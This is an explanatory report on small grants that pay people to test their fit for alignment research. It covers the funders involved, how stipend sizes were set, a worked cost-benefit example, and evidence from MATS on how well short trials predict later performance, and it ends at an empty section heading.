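# Small grants as cheap tests of personal fit for alignment research

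## What the grants are and who makes them

Some philanthropic funders pay people to spend a few months trying alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. The money mostly covers living costs, so that recipients can step away from a job or postpone the next one while they study, attempt a project and find out whether the work suits them. In June 2023, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made grants from 2017 to 2026, awarded Bart Bussmann a two-month stipend of $9,057 to test his suitability for technical alignment research and pick a research direction. His planned output included a written reflection on the two months.

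This report uses "exploration grant" for money that covers someone's living costs while they try a field for a few months. Funders call these upskilling, career transition or career development grants. The grantee hopes to learn about personal fit, which is how well a person is likely to do in a line of work compared with others who might do it. Someone can enjoy alignment research, learn it quickly and still be a poor fit if most of the other candidates would do it much better. A grant like Bussmann's is a cheap test of fit in the sense that two months of living costs are small compared with the commitment the grant helps someone decide on, which might be a doctorate or a change of career.

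Exploration grants are hard to separate from other grants. Many grants labelled "upskilling" go to people who have already decided to enter the field and only want the skills, and many exploration grants also pay for research that has some value whatever the grantee concludes about their fit. The funders' published totals don't separate these purposes, so the figures below cover whole programmes and overstate the spending on exploration itself.

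### The Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF belonged to EA Funds, a project that pools donations from people in the effective altruism movement and has expert managers distribute them. Over its lifetime it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. *April 2023*, a report on the fund's payouts (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), records 327 grants totaling $12.16 million paid between January 2022 and April 2023, an average of about $37,000. Applications rose from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

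Money then got tighter. The fund raised its bar for applications at the end of 2022 and again several times in 2023, with the peak around September. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reported 141 grants totaling $5.36 million over the eleven months from May 2023. The average grant was almost unchanged at about $38,000, but the acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%. Bussmann's grant dates from this period.

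The averages say little about exploration, because the LTFF also paid for organisations, workshops and established researchers. The 2022 to 2023 list includes $401,537 for an academic group on AI governance and $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs junior alignment researchers with mentors. A few entries on the same list mention testing fit outright, and their sizes vary a great deal:

- Amrita Nair received $1,000 for three months of study in technical AI safety, to test personal fit and perhaps move into an alignment career.
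- Max Kaufmann received $20,000 for four months, as an early-career researcher taking a year to pursue research and test fit.
- Magdalena Wache received $62,040 for nine months of part-time research, partly to test her fit for theoretical work.

Per month, that is about $330 for Nair, $5,000 for Kaufmann and $6,900 for Wache. Bussmann's grant comes to about $4,500.

The fund's eligibility rules were fairly permissive. It was open to people starting their careers, people considering a switch and people with several years of experience. Applicants had to show evidence of the skills their plan required, though a remarkable application could itself count as evidence. Applicants for career support also had to show a strong interest in a priority area such as risks from advanced AI.

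### How the LTFF set a stipend

Caleb Parikh, then the director of EA Funds, explained the fund's usual method in an appendix to the report by Bergal and colleagues. The rule of thumb was to offer roughly 70% of what the grantee would earn in industry, and managers used it especially for new and unproven people. Once a manager had decided that someone was worth funding, the steps were these:

1. Estimate what the person would earn for similar work in industry, in the place where they plan to spend the grant.
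2. Compare the amount they asked for with 70% of that salary.
3. If the two are close, grant the amount requested.
4. If they are far apart, consider moving the grant up or down in light of other factors, such as the person's track record. Managers were readier to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the figure. For an engineer who could earn $150,000 a year, seventy percent is $105,000, or $8,750 a month, so a request for about $26,000 to cover three months would go through unchanged.

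Parikh gave reasons both for paying grantees well and for limiting their pay. The fund wanted people to be able to move into valuable work without a huge sacrifice, and some of its grantees could have earned over $400,000 a year doing similar research at AI companies. Grantees also went without the health insurance, office space, operations support and job security that an employer would provide. But the fund also wanted to conserve its money and deter what Parikh called "grifters". Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, described the same rule as "industry minus 30%" and added that it let applicants work out a sensible request themselves, without long negotiations. He saw it as a compromise between pay so low that talented people stay in industry and pay so high that it attracts people who want light supervision and little pressure to show progress.

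Habryka also thought that self-employed people should get 20 to 40% more, to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. He did not say how the two adjustments combine, but applying one after the other would bring a grant to between 84 and 98% of an industry salary. By 2023, after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had removed a large source of funding for this kind of work, he was rethinking the policy. He was unsure whether the fund should lower stipends and accept losing some talent.

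In practice the rule seems to have worked more like a ceiling than a wage scale. Bussmann's grant corresponds to about $54,000 a year, which is 70% of about $78,000. That may have been a fair estimate of his industry salary, or he may have asked for less than the rule allowed. Nair's $1,000 for three months was far below 70% of an industry salary.

### Closure and successor

The LTFF no longer exists. Its managers announced the closure in August 2026, and Parikh gave his own account of the reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), stressing that other managers might disagree with parts of it. The fund had few peers in AI safety when it began in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers had high-volume programmes, including some for career transition grants. The LTFF had also relied on part-time managers whose main work was research or running organisations, and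 they now had other work they considered more valuable.

His remaining reason concerned the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which houses EA Funds and had to carry the legal and reputational risk of whatever the LTFF funded. This bears directly on exploration grants, since Parikh listed grants to individuals among those that could be legally complex, along with grants to for-profit companies and for work close to policy advocacy. Such grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he found himself adjusting what he would consider to fit CEA's constraints.

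About $3.7 million remained. The managers assigned roughly $2.8 million to existing applicants and other projects within the fund's scope, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several funders choose projects together and split the cost. The other $0.9 million or so was a seed grant to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched the same day, 11 August 2026. The successor has a new name because Parikh thought that the LTFF's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people and that a new team should earn its own record. Giving What We Can, a charity that assesses funds for donors, took a similar view. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*, it declined to apply its evaluation of the LTFF to the new fund.

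Individuals can still apply, and training for researchers is within scope, but the emphasis has moved towards new organisations. EA Funds argues in *Transformative AI Fund* that the field has built plenty of courses, fellowships and research programmes to develop people, but much less to start the organisations that would employ them. Typical grants run from $10,000 to $150,000, so Bussmann's grant would fall just under the usual minimum.

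### Coefficient Giving

The second long-running source is the career development and transition programme of Coefficient Giving, the large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The two funders were never fully separate. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45% of the LTFF's money in 2022, and Asya Bergal worked there while she chaired the LTFF. The LTFF began trying to increase its independence in 2023.

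Open Philanthropy started the programme in 2020 mainly to pay for graduate study. It later opened the programme to people further along in their careers and said explicitly that other activities qualified, though it still expected degrees to account for a large share of the grants. Eligible activities now include unpaid internships, independent study, postdocs, professional certificates, online courses and "career transition and exploration periods", according to Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*. The programme covers careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks, so biosecurity and policy are eligible as well as alignment.

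Several of Coefficient Giving's example applicants want funding for three to six months. One, a former senior machine learning engineer at an AI company, would spend six months on independent study and investigating career options in AI risk. Another, a management consultant, would spend three months exploring ways to apply existing skills and applying for jobs. Both are still exploring their options. A third, a recent physics PhD, has already chosen interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models) and plans six months of self-study and projects to build the necessary skills. All three can apply to the same programme on the same form.

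The application is short. Applicants send a proposal and a personal statement of at most 250 words each, a budget of up to half a page, a CV and any university transcripts, and answer further questions on the form. A short video interview may follow, and the funder aims to review proposals within six weeks. It accepts that plans may be uncertain or even unlikely to work out, but wants to see that the applicant has thought about them critically. It may turn down strong candidates who have equivalent support elsewhere, because it wants its money to make a difference.

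Coefficient Giving refers applicants who want career ideas to a list from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches careers and advises people on them. People often read its guides, which argue for testing personal fit, before they apply for funding. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a biology software company and later received one of Coefficient Giving's grants, drew on 80,000 Hours' material when he decided that AI safety was among the most pressing problems he could work on.

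Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's giving, reports in *Support for Career Development and Transitions* that the programme made $7,486,651 in grants from 2022 to 2025. It last updated that figure in June 2025, so the final year is probably incomplete. It doesn't give the number of recipients, so the average grant can't be calculated. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot Impact for several weeks but make the final decisions itself.

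### BlueDot Impact

BlueDot is a nonprofit best known for its courses on AI safety and biosecurity. It offers two kinds of grant that can pay for exploration, one for amounts below $20,000 and one for amounts above.

BlueDot's Rapid Grants go up to $20,000. BlueDot says in *Rapid Grants* that an application takes about 15 minutes and a decision about five days. The grants can pay for time to explore or start something new, as well as for computing power, conference travel and meetups. BlueDot pays the money as a lump sum, and the grantee must submit a short report within 60 days of finishing. BlueDot says that its own course participants, alumni and facilitators, and active members of the field, have a better chance of getting a grant.

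BlueDot's Career Transition Grants run from $20,000 to $200,000 and require a full-time commitment. *Career Transition Grants* lists testing "an uncertain but potentially high-impact career path" as a possible use. Applicants supply evidence of recent work, samples, milestones, a budget and an explanation of how the work could reduce catastrophic risk. The form takes about 45 minutes and the decision about two weeks. Grantees have regular check-ins with BlueDot and return unspent money if they find a full-time job. BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or doctorates, which Open Philanthropy set up its programme to support.

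By late 2026 BlueDot had awarded $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants and $5.3 million across 84 Career Transition Grants, according to BlueDot's *Grants*. The average Rapid Grant was about $3,200 and the average Career Transition Grant about $63,000. Neither programme can send money to 23 countries, including China and India, whereas Coefficient Giving takes applications from any country.

### How small is small?

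| Programme | Size of grant | Average |
|---|---|---|
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | Set case by case | About $37,000 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually $10,000 to $150,000 | None published yet |
| Coefficient Giving, career development | Based on the applicant's budget | Total only: $7.5 million, 2022 to 2025 |
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | About $3,200 |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About $63,000 |

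At Bussmann's stipend of about $4,500 a month, the average Rapid Grant would last three weeks, although the total includes meetups and travel costs, which lower the average. The average Career Transition Grant would last fourteen months, and the largest possible one more than three and a half years. BlueDot's $200,000 ceiling is 200 times Nair's $1,000, and a funder could describe either as a way to test a career. That description fits the largest grants less well. In October 2022 the LTFF gave John Burden $209,501 for two years of technical AI safety research, so a grant at BlueDot's ceiling would pay for nearly two years of the work it would be testing someone for.

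## The argument for paying people to find out

The case for exploration grants rests on four premises:

1. People differ greatly in how well they would do alignment research.
2. Neither they nor a funder can tell well in advance who would do it well.
3. A few months of trying the work reveals much of the answer.
4. The answer is worth more than it costs to get.

The argument depends on four assumptions. People must differ enough in their fit for alignment research that it matters who enters the field. A CV and an interview must leave that fit uncertain, since otherwise a funder could skip the trial. The trial must also reveal enough about fit, and cost enough less than the career step it informs, to be a good use of the money.

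### How much people differ, and how well anyone can predict it

*How to find the right career for you*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' current career guide, gives evidence that people differ in how well they perform and that performance is hard to predict. It cites a study of leaders in a range of fields, in which the top 10% of performers made about half of the contributions and the bottom 50% made about 15%. On those figures, the average person in the top tenth contributes about 17 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. The gaps tend to be wider in complex work such as research.

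These numbers come from other fields, and 80,000 Hours accepts that luck explains some of the spread. Two equally skilled researchers can pick questions that look equally promising, and one can turn out to be much easier. A trial can only help with the part of the gap that comes from skill, but even a fraction of a 17-fold gap would be large.

80,000 Hours uses a 2022 reanalysis of a century of hiring research to assess how well job performance can be predicted. The researchers measured how strongly each selection method correlates with later performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. Structured interviews had the highest correlation, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.33 for work samples, in which candidates do a short graded project resembling the job, 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.07 for years of experience. Squaring 0.42 gives about 0.18,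 so structured interviews account for less than a fifth of the variation in performance. These figures cover only the first couple of years in a job, and longer-range predictions are probably worse.

The correlations are lower than they would be across the whole population, because people who apply for a job have already selected themselves as plausible candidates. People who apply for grants have done the same, so the figures seem a fair guide to how well a grantmaker can judge applicants. If anything, they are too high, since a grantmaker with a 250-word proposal has less information than an employer who runs structured interviews.

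80,000 Hours concludes that people should get as close as they can to doing the actual work and see how it goes. The 0.33 figure for work samples is the closest available estimate of how well that kind of test predicts performance, though a grant funds a much longer trial than an employer's exercise. The argument for exploration grants depends on the extra months revealing considerably more about fit than a short exercise would.

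Finding out is worth the cost if the value of the information is greater, meaning how much better a decision is expected to turn out because someone learned something first. Information that couldn't change the decision has no value in this sense. 80,000 Hours therefore tells readers to start with the uncertainties that would most change their ranking of options, and to stop investigating once their best guess stops changing. It also says that choices that are harder to reverse deserve more effort. Medical school can justify months of investigation, while a job that is easy to leave needs much less.

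By that standard, a six-month trial makes sense before a doctorate that takes four to six years, but less sense before a job that would reveal the answer in six months. The trial has no value as a test for someone who will enter the field whatever happens.

### The ladder of tests

80,000 Hours recommends that people treat a career choice as a hypothesis. They rank their options by a best guess, list what they are unsure of, test it and revise the ranking. The tests form a ladder, with the cheapest at the bottom:

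1. Read about the work (2 to 5 hours).
2. Talk to people who do it (2 to 20 hours).
3. Do a short project, volunteer or apply for jobs (1 to 4 weeks).
4. Take an internship, a work placement or a course of graduate study (2 to 24 months).

An exploration grant of two to six months pays for one of the shorter tests on the top rung. The lower rungs seldom need a grant because people can fit them into evenings and holidays, although BlueDot's Rapid Grants can cover a short project. The lower rungs come first because many people can learn from them whether the work suits them. 80,000 Hours gives the example of people who want to try economics and immediately apply for a master's degree, when they could have started with a textbook. Similarly, someone who finds twenty hours of alignment reading dull has no reason to leave a job for six months to learn more.

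AI safety has plenty of short entry-level programs. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists a three-day online hackathon, a 30-hour project sprint run by BlueDot and a seven-day bootcamp. The closest substitutes for an exploration grant are fellowships of about three months, in which a senior scientist mentors a small team, but places are scarce. MATS, formerly SERI MATS, accepted about 5% of applicants for its summer 2026 round. Funders have also paid for group trials. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) includes $85,000 for AI Safety Camp, where selected applicants test their fit for AI safety research together.

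Some tests of alignment ability can take hundreds of hours. According to a rough test from Google DeepMind, cited in 80,000 Hours' older career review *AI safety technical research*, anyone who can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours is probably worth interviewing as a research engineer. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work, or thirty weeks at ten hours a week. For theoretical research, 80,000 Hours suggests reading about a topic for 10 to 100 hours, then spending perhaps as long again trying to come up with new ideas about it. People with savings or free evenings can do all of this without funding. A grant lets someone with a full-time job and a family work on a 300-hour test full time and finish in about eight weeks instead of thirty.

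80,000 Hours adds that for many people the best test would be an ordinary job as a machine learning engineer. The job costs a funder nothing and pays the person, though it tests engineering more than research judgement.

The organisation's 2026 advice is more urgent. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, its co-founder Benjamin Todd advised people who want to move into work on AI risk within months to take a crash course (eleven readings and a BlueDot course), choose a path, network, apply widely and build one portfolio project. He also recommended a three-month guide by Matt Beard, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, who tells readers to start with tests that fit into a weekend or a few evenings. The advice is urgent because AI systems may soon automate AI research. Forecasters Todd had spoken to put the chance of this beginning in 2026 at around 10%, and he cited a 60%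 estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic for the end of 2028. On those odds, a two-year test could use up much of the time in which its result would matter.

When Todd told Qureshi that people could get in within a couple of months, he was talking mainly about operations, communications and policy. Technical research may take several years of preparation, according to the career review. His five steps don't include a funded period of exploration, but applying widely serves some of the same purpose. The career guide recommends applying to many jobs as an experiment, because employers are usually best placed to predict who will perform well. If that's right, a grant is most useful to people whom employers turn down or won't yet consider.

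### Why each funder pays

Adam Gleave, then one of the LTFF's managers, argued in 2020 that employers avoid risky hires and are right to do so. Firing people damages morale, and internships and probation periods take up a lot of supervisors' time. As a result, people who might be excellent but might also disappoint often get no offer. A grant lets such a person work independently for a while and build a portfolio, which makes them a safer hire. Gleave was more doubtful about independent work as a long-term arrangement.

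Thomas Larsen, a guest manager at the LTFF, described a different use, in which the funder itself acts on the result of the trial. He said the fund was often keen to give people roughly six months to try alignment research, and could continue its support if they seemed to be doing well. He reasoned similarly about a team of four who had started a project at SERI MATS and asked for $167,480 to continue it. None of them had an established research record, but in his write-up for Bergal and colleagues he said he was excited about giving them a chance and seeing how they did.

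Some grantees received support in stages. Max Kaufmann received $7,000 in April 2022, then the $20,000 grant in November that was partly to test his fit, and then $45,000 in March 2023 for nine months of work with the researcher Owain Evans and others. Amrita Nair received $1,000 for a test of fit, then $5,000 for a specific experiment. Bergal and colleagues don't give the reasons for the later grants, so it's unclear whether the trials led to them. Gleave said the bar tended to be higher for renewals than for first grants. The fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but not to renew a grant for one that clearly wasn't working.

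The LTFF gave a different formal reason. In a note on upskilling grants, which the fund's legal team requested, Bergal and colleagues explain that the fund pays qualified people to research issues like alignment so that they become more knowledgeable and perhaps change careers. The note doesn't mention testing fit. The three reasons lead to different judgments of a grant whose recipient studies for six months and then returns to their old job. The grant achieved part of the purpose stated in the note, because the grantee knows more. By Larsen's standard, the fund has learned not to renew. By Gleave's, the grant achieved little unless an employer later takes an interest in the portfolio.

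Coefficient Giving funds exploration as one of several ways to build "career capital", meaning the skills, connections and credentials that help someone get later jobs. It asks applicants how the activity will help them enter a career in which they could make a substantial contribution. It is open to quite exploratory plans, such as a machine learning professor's one-year sabbatical to look for ways into AI safety, but an applicant who only wanted to find out whether they were suited to the work would still have to explain what career might follow.

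The closest match to the 80,000 Hours method is BlueDot's Career Transition Grants. Applicants don't need a fixed plan, but they do need "a serious hypothesis, a way to test it" and a plan that will produce useful work or information even if the original path fails. Grantees send weekly updates on the evidence they have gathered and how their thinking has changed, and use their check-ins with BlueDot to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan. Since applicants must also show recent work, most successful ones will probably have already taken the method's earlier tests.

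### What each party learns

The applicant learns things that nobody else can observe directly, such as whether the daily work is bearable. 80,000 Hours calls hour-to-hour engagement the biggest predictor of job satisfaction, and says people tend to picture a career's image and status but know little about a typical day. The applicant also learns how fast they improve, which is probably a better guide to long-term success than their current level.

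The funder sees reports, finished work and whatever comes up in check-ins. That may be enough to decide on further support, but a grantee who hopes for a renewal has a reason to describe the grant period favourably. Later employers see only the portfolio, any reference and how the person does in an interview, and they never hear from the people who gave up.

So the same trial can work for one party and fail for another. A grantee who discovers after six weeks that they dislike research has learned what they needed to know, and the funder avoids paying for a second grant, but employers have learned nothing. Another grantee may have been confident of their fit all along and only needed a good paper to convince an employer. Gleave's reason for the grant then holds even though the grantee found out nothing new.

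### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100 people apply to a funder, 20 of them are suited to alignment research, and nobody can tell which 20. The funder gives each of the 100 a $20,000 trial. In the trial, 80% of the suited people and 20% of the unsuited pass, and the funder gives everyone who passes a further $200,000.

1. The trials cost 100 × $20,000 = $2 million.
2. Of the 20 suited people, 16 pass. The other 4 are false negatives: the trial wrongly suggests that they are unsuited.
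3. Of the 80 unsuited people, 64 fail. The other 16 are false positives: the trial wrongly suggests that they are suited.
4. Further support for the 32 who pass costs 32 × $200,000 = $6.4 million.
5. The total is $8.4 million for 16 suited researchers, or $525,000 each.

If the funder skipped the trial and gave all 100 people $200,000, it would spend $20 million to support 20 suited researchers, or $1 million each. The trial nearly halves that cost, even though it is far from accurate and half of the people who pass are unsuited. The funder saves the $13.6 million it would otherwise have given to the 68 people who fail. With these error rates, the trial lowers the cost per suited researcher as long as it costs less than $96,000 per person.

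The same numbers show why cheaper tests come first. Suppose a free ten-hour exercise screened out half of the unsuited people and none of the suited, and the trial was just as accurate for those who remained. The funder would then run 60 trials for $1.2 million and support 24 people for $4.8 million. Sixteen of the 24 would still be suited, at a total cost of $375,000 per suited person.

The model leaves out the salary that applicants give up. If $20,000 were 70% of what each could have earned in industry, the 100 applicants would together lose about $860,000 during the trials, or roughly $54,000 for each suited researcher supported. The model also leaves out the value of the work they produce. If each trial produced research worth $20,000, that would offset the cost of testing, and the cost per suited researcher would fall to $400,000.

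Cost per researcher leaves out the suited people whom the funder turns away. This matters little if the funder has only $8.4 million, because without trials that sum would support 42 people, about eight of them suited, compared with 16 suited people with trials. But a funder with plenty of money could spend another $11.6 million to support all 100 applicants, including the four suited people the trial would miss, which comes to $2.9 million for each of the four. It should skip the trial and fund everyone if it values a suited researcher at more than $2.9 million, and fund nobody if it values one at less than $525,000. Between those values the trial is worth running, and it is most valuable at $1 million, where a funder without it would be indifferent between supporting everyone and supporting no one. If a small share of researchers make most of the contributions, one of the four people turned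 away could be worth far more than $2.9 million.

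## What a few months of work can reveal

The worked example used invented pass rates of 80% for suited people and 20% for unsuited ones. The real rates must depend a good deal on how grantees spend their time. Many do independent research, without an employer, supervisor or university post. This is cheap to fund and easy to start, but the results are hard to interpret.

### Working alone

Someone who works alone for four months and produces very little may have no aptitude for research. They may also be a capable researcher who got lonely, had never had to plan their own weeks, or picked an intractable problem. An employer would have given them colleagues, deadlines and a problem that someone senior thought promising, so the funder has learned little about how they would do in a team. If the funder turns away a capable researcher because of the trial, the result is a false negative. False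 positives happen too, since a disciplined person can write respectable blog posts without any sense of which problems matter.

Slow feedback makes both errors harder to catch, because even experienced people struggle to judge alignment ideas. In the grant write-ups by Bergal and colleagues, Oliver Habryka strongly disagreed with the direction of Alexander Turner's research but still ranked the LTFF's grants to Turner among its best in recent years. He judged Vanessa Kosoy's highly mathematical work mainly from references and her contributions to other discussions, and had found nobody who could explain it to him in a fairly straightforward way. Turner and Kosoy had both been publishing for years, so a newcomer's first three months of theory would be even harder to assess.

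Some kinds of alignment research are easier to check than others. Matthew Gray, a guest manager at the fund, thought a main benefit of interpretability research was that other people could easily verify and replicate it. A few months of experiments on a small model will probably reveal more about someone's ability than a few months of theory.

The person doing the trial may not be able to tell whether it resembles the job. Jonas Hallgren, who spent three months thinking about how to run a job-testing course for AI safety, noted that participants won't do the real work for years and so can't judge how realistic their exercises are. He concluded that feedback on the exercises would most likely have to come from professionals in the field.

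### The dispute over independent research

In December 2020, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund answered questions from the public on an online forum. Adam Gleave, who valued grants as a way to make risky hires safer, doubted that many people could do great work independently over the long term. He wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit the applicant. A commenter objected that organisations had too few openings for everyone who wanted to help, and that entry-level AI safety jobs were so competitive that a rejection was weak evidence the person would have done badly. Asya Bergal agreed, and gave this as one reason she was excited about funding independent work.

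Gleave also largely agreed. He often saw extremely talented people rejected by AI doctoral programmes that he was sure would have accepted them a few years earlier. He was happy to provide "bridge" funding for people who were likely to meet the hiring bar in the next few years. But he thought organisations had huge advantages in structure and mentorship. If they were growing too slowly, he would rather help them grow than see a large fraction of the field work alone. The commenter replied that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors, and that independent researchers now had more support than those founders did.

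The founders' example shows that people can succeed without a mentor, but not how often, since it leaves out everyone who tried and gave up. The scarcity of jobs is a stronger argument for exploration grants, because a funder can give a chance to someone employers turned away for lack of space. Gleave's own view weakens the case for using the grants as tests. If great work is hard to do alone, many people who would do well in an organisation will do badly in a solo trial.

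The argument resumed in June 2021, in the comments on *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime!*, an announcement by Jonas Vollmer, then the head of EA Funds. A commenter called xccf described the LTFF's managers as sceptical of independent researchers, and cited a small review in which independent researchers had outperformed organisations among the fund's grantees. Habryka disagreed, saying he knew of almost no other funder that had supported so many independent researchers. But he thought independent research was "a pretty big trap" for certain people, who could waste their talent and have some bad experiences. Vollmer also defended the fund's record, but said that independent research was psychologically and intellectually hard. According to xccf, applicants knew their own psychology and options much better than a busy grantmaker did.

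xccf then argued that graduate school could waste just as much talent and lasted five to ten times as long, so a funder should be five to ten times as hesitant to pay for it. Habryka was in fact more hesitant to recommend graduate school than independent research, but he disputed the arithmetic. Many people leave a doctorate when it doesn't suit them, so the risk doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the programme. xccf accepted this and suggested that the fund tell independent researchers they could quit at any time and give back the rest of the money. Habryka thought the fund had done so a few times, but he wasn't confident.

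The suggestion seems right, since the freedom to leave limits the damage in both cases. It also asks a lot of the grantee, because someone who has left a job and stops after six weeks would have to return the money for their living costs just when they have no other income. A funder that wants people to stop early could let them keep another month's stipend while they look for work.

### Joseph Bloom's grant

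In 2023 the LTFF gave Joseph Bloom $50,000 to study decision transformers, AI models that learn to choose actions from records of past behaviour. He had already published a promising result on the topic, and a reference placed him among the top three participants in ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application for the fund, nevertheless encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations first, because he thought people were generally more productive there than on their own. Those jobs were competitive, and Bloom would probably not get one. Larsen wrote that in that case it seemed great to pay him to do independent research.

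Bloom later received more money through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, and described his progress there. He spent the first three months of that grant working with Jay Bailey on a model that navigates a simple grid. After several negative results, they found and altered some of the model's internal representations of the grid. He then worked with Matthew Watkins on how language models represent the spelling of words.

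The work went more slowly than Bloom had expected, and he didn't feel he could claim it had advanced the field much. He attributed the limited impact partly to his choice of topic. He had bet that language models would be harder to interpret than they turned out to be, and other researchers made fast progress on them while he studied something simpler. Some researchers liked his results but suggested that the slow pace might be a reason to change direction.

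With the agreement of his two main funders, Joseph Bloom switched to sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into concepts that people can often recognise. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who mentored him at MATS, supervised the switch, and another funder gave Bloom six more months of support. Bloom went on to co-found Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research. According to MATS's alumni profile, *Joseph Bloom*, he also wrote a software package for sparse autoencoders and is now Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

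A funder who judged Bloom only on those first months under the Manifund grant could easily have underrated him as competent but unremarkable, because choosing the wrong topic is weak evidence about someone's ability. Bloom changed course after consulting other researchers, which a more isolated grantee might not have been able to do. This is only one case, though, and Bloom looked promising before anyone paid him. People who leave the field after their projects stall have less reason to publish an account of what happened.

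### Trials with a mentor

MATS runs a more structured trial. For 12 weeks, fellows get a mentor, a research manager, an office and a cohort of peers. In the announcement of its Winter 2027 programme, MATS reports that it has 631 alumni and that 75% of those who graduated before 2026 work in AI safety or security. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 profiles from MATS and eight other fellowships, found a similar share, around 80%. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. MATS also accepts so few applicants that most of the selection happens before the trial begins.

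MATS's clearer advantage as a test is that somebody qualified watches the fellow work. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked mentors what the scholars they had evaluated could achieve within a year. The mentors thought 77% could write a paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team and 16% could found an organisation. These are guesses, but nobody is in a position to make them about a person who has worked alone for three months.

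MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that they were most persuaded by having worked with a candidate directly, or by a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. These counted for more than interviews or even publications. Gleave's hope that grantees could become safer hires by building a portfolio of independent work therefore looks weaker than it did in 2020. A portfolio still helps, but it may not replace a reference. MATS's 2025 alumni survey drew 123 respondents, mostly engaged and successful alumni. Of these, 21 credited a reference from their mentor and 32 credited better research or technical skills.

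Some of the people MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. So people who would struggle alone can succeed in a mentored trial, and people who would do well with a mentor can fail a solo one. Which error matters more depends on what the person will do next. In 2023 Caleb Parikh noted that MATS had fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship would, and that many fellows had gone on to independent projects funded by the LTFF.

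More than 80% of MATS fellows who apply for a further 6 to 12 months of funding get it, whereas 32% of people passed the trial in the worked example. The MATS rate may be higher because MATS selects its fellows carefully, or because fellows who did badly don't apply.

BlueDot's Career Transition Grants, with their milestones, weekly updates and check-ins, fall between MATS and a solo grant. The regular contact should reveal a stalled project much sooner than a final report would, and BlueDot may introduce grantees to experts who can give feedback. But BlueDot promises advice on the transition, not day-to-day supervision of the research, so grantees may still have to find someone who can judge their ideas.

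A structured programme requires money and, above all, senior researchers' time. The MATS stipend is $6,400 a month, or $19,200 for the programme, which is close to the $20,000 trial in the worked example. MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, and for up to $16,000 a month of computing on technical projects. A fellow who used the full computing budget would cost $67,200, not counting housing or staff. Mentors are harder to add than money because each can supervise only a few people before the quality drops.

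Structured trials also exclude some people. MATS prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London and considers remote participation only for exceptional candidates. It helps with visas, but someone with young children or a sick parent may still be unable to take part. BlueDot doesn't give Career Transition Grants to anyone who needs to keep a job, even a part-time one, or who lives in a country where it can't send money. A small solo grant can support people whom neither programme will take.

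### How well short trials predict

80,000 Hours uses a correlation of 0.33 between work samples and later job performance. This estimate comes from Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) and is lower than the older estimate of 0.54, which Hallgren relied on when arguing for job tests. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had often adjusted their correlations upwards too far to allow for candidates whom employers never hired. Work samples account for about 11% of the variation in performance on the new estimate, compared with 29% on the old one.

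Even 0.33 may not carry over to exploration grants. An employer can give every candidate the same task and grade the results against each other, but grantees choose their own problems, and experts may disagree about the answers. The hiring studies also cover mostly ordinary jobs, while a funder cares more about whether someone will eventually make an important contribution to research, which could take many years and depend more on luck. But four months of work provides much more evidence than an afternoon's exercise, if someone competent reviews it.

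The closest evidence on alignment research comes from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's own data. Scores on a coding test predicted admission to MATS fairly well but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, another part of the analysis, covers an exercise in which applicants assessed a hypothetical research direction. Mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade among the people they wanted to work with, compared with 12% of those graded below expectations. These figures show that the grades were related to mentors' choices, but they don't measure how the fellows then performed.

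Information from the application as a whole did somewhat better, accounting for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts, according to *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. The samples were small, at 55 to 67 fellows each, and included only people MATS had already admitted, a restriction that tends to lower such figures. Still, the results support the premise that nobody can reliably predict who will do good work. The analysis attributes much of the remaining variation to factors such as the project and the fit between fellow and mentor. This weakens the trial as a test, because a disappointing rating after three months may mean only that the fellow had the wrong mentor.

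Different ways of judging the same three months also give different results. Fellows write a research plan during the programme, and reviewers score it. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compared these scores with mentors' ratings and found correlations of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts. The reviewers' scores also had almost no relationship with whether fellows later published. Reviewers and mentors may each have been judging a real but different quality. But a funder who sees only a grantee's written plan and final report should be cautious about judging the person's research ability from them.

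### The worked example with a less accurate trial

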